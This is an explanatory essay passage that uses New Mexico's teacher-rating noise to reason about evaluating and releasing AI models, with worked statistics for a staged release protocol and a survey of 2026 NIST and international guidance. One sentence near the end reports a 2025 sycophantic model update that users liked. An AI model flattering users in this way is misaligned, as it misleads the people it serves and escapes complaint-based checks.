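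New Mexico's teacher ratings show how much noise can remain after several measures are combined. The state rated teachers on five levels using achievement, observations, surveys and attendance. In *The Consistency of Composite Ratings of Teacher Effectiveness*, Doan, Schweig and Mihaly (2019) simulated a second evaluation of the same teachers in the same year, 2015–16. About 40 percent would have received a different rating, though 97 percent would have stayed within one level of the original. A teacher would therefore seldom fall from the top level to the bottom, but could easily cross a single cutoff that carried consequences.

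According to NCTQ's summary of the study, value-added caused the most inconsistency, especially when it had a large weight, and five levels gave less consistent ratings than three. An invented example shows why. Suppose the standard error is 15 percent of the available points for value-added and 5 percent for everything else, and the total is out of 200. If value-added is worth 100 points, the standard error of the total is

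√(15² + 5²) ≈ 15.8 points

If it is worth 70 points, as in New Mexico's 2016–17 rules, the standard error falls to √(10.5² + 6.5²), or about 12.3. Now take a teacher whose true score is exactly in the middle of a level. The chance that two evaluations would give different ratings is:

| Weight of value-added | Levels 25 points wide | Levels 50 points wide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 21% |
| 35% | 48% | 8% |

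Teachers close to a cut-off are worse off. For someone exactly on the line, the chance is about half even with wide levels.

Wide levels make ratings more consistent by ignoring differences within each level, so the changes in rating that still occur mean more. NCTQ suggests having only as many levels as there are actions to take. A company choosing whether to release a model has perhaps three: release it, test it further, or reject it. Grading the model from A to E would add two more boundaries where noise could change the rating.

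The other remedies in the summary are using more observers, requiring a minimum number of survey responses and averaging value-added over three years. NCTQ also warns that relying on observations could make ratings more consistent but less accurate, because observers can be biased the same way every time.

New Mexico's teacher ratings were spread more widely across the levels than those of other states, and NCTQ's *Making a Difference* (2018) counted this as evidence that they measured teachers better. This is weak evidence, because adding noise to the scores would also have spread the ratings out.

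Using several measures helps most when their errors are independent. New Mexico told NCTQ that it reviewed teachers whose achievement and observation scores differed, and that it evaluated principals on such discrepancies. The review makes sense, but judging principals this way gives them a reason to rate teachers in line with the test scores. The two scores would then match more often, and the state would learn less from having both. The same can happen in AI testing if human graders see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own.

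### Audit and appeal

More data or a better formula won't correct a record that lists a pupil under the wrong teacher, so New Mexico had districts check which pupils belonged to which teacher before it calculated anything. It also published its formulas, which Houston's supplier had refused to do, so readers of the state's guide can check its arithmetic. The guide's example of the English teacher contains an error, giving one group's score as 0.296 in the table and 0.292 in the formula below it. The final answer is right, but only someone with the inputs could confirm that.

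To audit an AI evaluation, an auditor needs the exact model version, prompts, tool settings, transcripts and grades. The auditor can then rerun a sample and check the failures for crashed tools, answers the grader misread and requests the model refused. This work takes time and skill. Publishing the tasks would spoil them for later use, so an outside auditor may have to work under a confidentiality agreement. An audit can establish that the company calculated the score correctly, but not whether the score predicts anything useful.

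Appeals let affected people or companies point out errors the evaluator missed. They also introduce a bias, because people appeal only against errors that hurt them. Suppose a grader wrongly fails two equally good models on 10 of 500 tasks each. If only one developer appeals and gets its 10 marks back, its model's score rises by 2 percentage points and the other model now looks worse. The evaluator should therefore check every model for any fault that an appeal reveals. It should also review some passes, since developers have little reason to appeal against marks their models didn't earn.

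### A release protocol with numbers

These safeguards work better together if the company sets their order before it sees any results. The following protocol is an example with invented figures.

Suppose a company has one model answering customers' questions and eight candidates to replace it. The company first writes down its decision rule. Switching would cost about as much as 1 extra point of accuracy is worth, so the smallest meaningful gap is 1 point. Because a bad release would do much more harm than a good one would do good, the company wants a 90 percent probability that the true gap is larger than 1 point before switching. It also chooses the judge, the setup and the main analysis.

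The company then runs all eight candidates on 500 tasks and picks the highest scorer as the finalist. Because of the winner's curse, it uses that score only to make this choice.

Next, the finalist and the current model attempt tasks that nobody has used for training, for adjusting prompts or for the shortlist. If the two models' results differ on 10 percent of tasks, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points with 500 tasks and 0.7 with 2,000. With no prior reason to favour either model, reaching 90 percent takes a lead of

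1 + 1.28 × standard error

which is 2.8 points with 500 tasks or 1.9 with 2,000. The finalist's chance of passing depends on its true lead:

| True lead | Passes with 500 tasks | Passes with 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | Under 1% |
| 1 point | 10% | 10% |
| 2 points | 28% | 55% |
| 3 points | 55% | 94% |

The larger test mostly helps the company avoid rejecting good models. With 500 tasks, the company would have an almost 50% chance of rejecting a model that is 3 points better.

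If the finalist fails, the company shouldn't keep testing new candidates until one passes. If five candidates are each exactly 1 point better, each has a 10 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, if each faces a fresh set of tasks. A written limit on the number of attempts deals with this problem. Reusing the same tasks adds another, because developers learn from each result what scores well, so each attempt needs new tasks.

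A finalist that passes still needs checking by a second method. Here, experienced staff compare 300 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the company stops the release if staff prefer the new model in fewer than 45 percent of pairs. This rule would stop the release only about 4 percent of the time if staff like the two models equally, and about 96 percent of the time if they prefer the old model by 60 to 40. The check can catch a judge that rewards a style people dislike, but not a fault that staff also miss.

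Finally, the company gives the new model to a small, randomly chosen group of customers and compares them with an equal group that keeps the old one. Suppose 1 percent of conversations normally lead to a serious complaint. After 10,000 conversations with each model, the company restores the old one if the new model's complaint rate is at least 0.3 percentage points higher. If the models are equally good, this happens less than 2 percent of the time. If the new model doubles the complaint rate, the company will almost certainly restore the old one, but if the rate rises only from 1 to 1.2 percent, the chance is about one in four. These figures assume that conversations are independent and that the company checks the data once. To check every day, it needs a method designed for repeated looks, such as the betting method described earlier.

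If the new model passes, the company offers it to a larger group and repeats the comparison, which can now detect smaller problems. Each stage delays the benefit of a better model, so an urgent security fix may justify fewer stages. A company can't recall published weights, so they need more testing before release.

A complaint rule would probably not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025, because users liked it. For faults like this, the protocol needs someone with the authority to stop a release because of a worrying pattern that no score measures.

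### What official guidance covers in 2026

The official document closest to the protocol's testing stages is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and South Korea. It advises outside evaluators who use existing tests to start by stating why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. It also recommends that they calculate whether a benchmark has enough items, prefer private questions or answers, and check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. The network considers automated tests useful for screening, alongside periodic human review, which is roughly the shortlist's role in the protocol.

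Under the guidance, grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This matters when a company has spent a year adjusting its prompts to the old model, because using them unchanged would put the new one at a disadvantage. Adjusting prompts can also fit a model too closely to the test, so the company should do it on separate tasks and finish before the confirmation stage.

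In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's report on statistical models, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty in more detail.

Two later NIST projects resemble other parts of the protocol. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis in three fields. Such testing provides independent confirmation on unseen tasks, but developers who can submit many versions and see each score will gradually learn about the hidden data. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST has also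 drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments from several "events" and tools. Organisations that use it to reach a single verdict will have to choose weights and cut-offs, as New Mexico did.

None of this guidance gives the company a decision rule. The International Network's scope excludes the interpretation of results, and NIST lists how to interpret and act on results among its open questions. OpenAI's reviews between research, internal use and outside release come closer to a staged decision, but they address whether a model is safe enough to advance to the next stage. A company replacing one acceptable model with another still has to decide how large a gain justifies the disruption and what would make it switch back.
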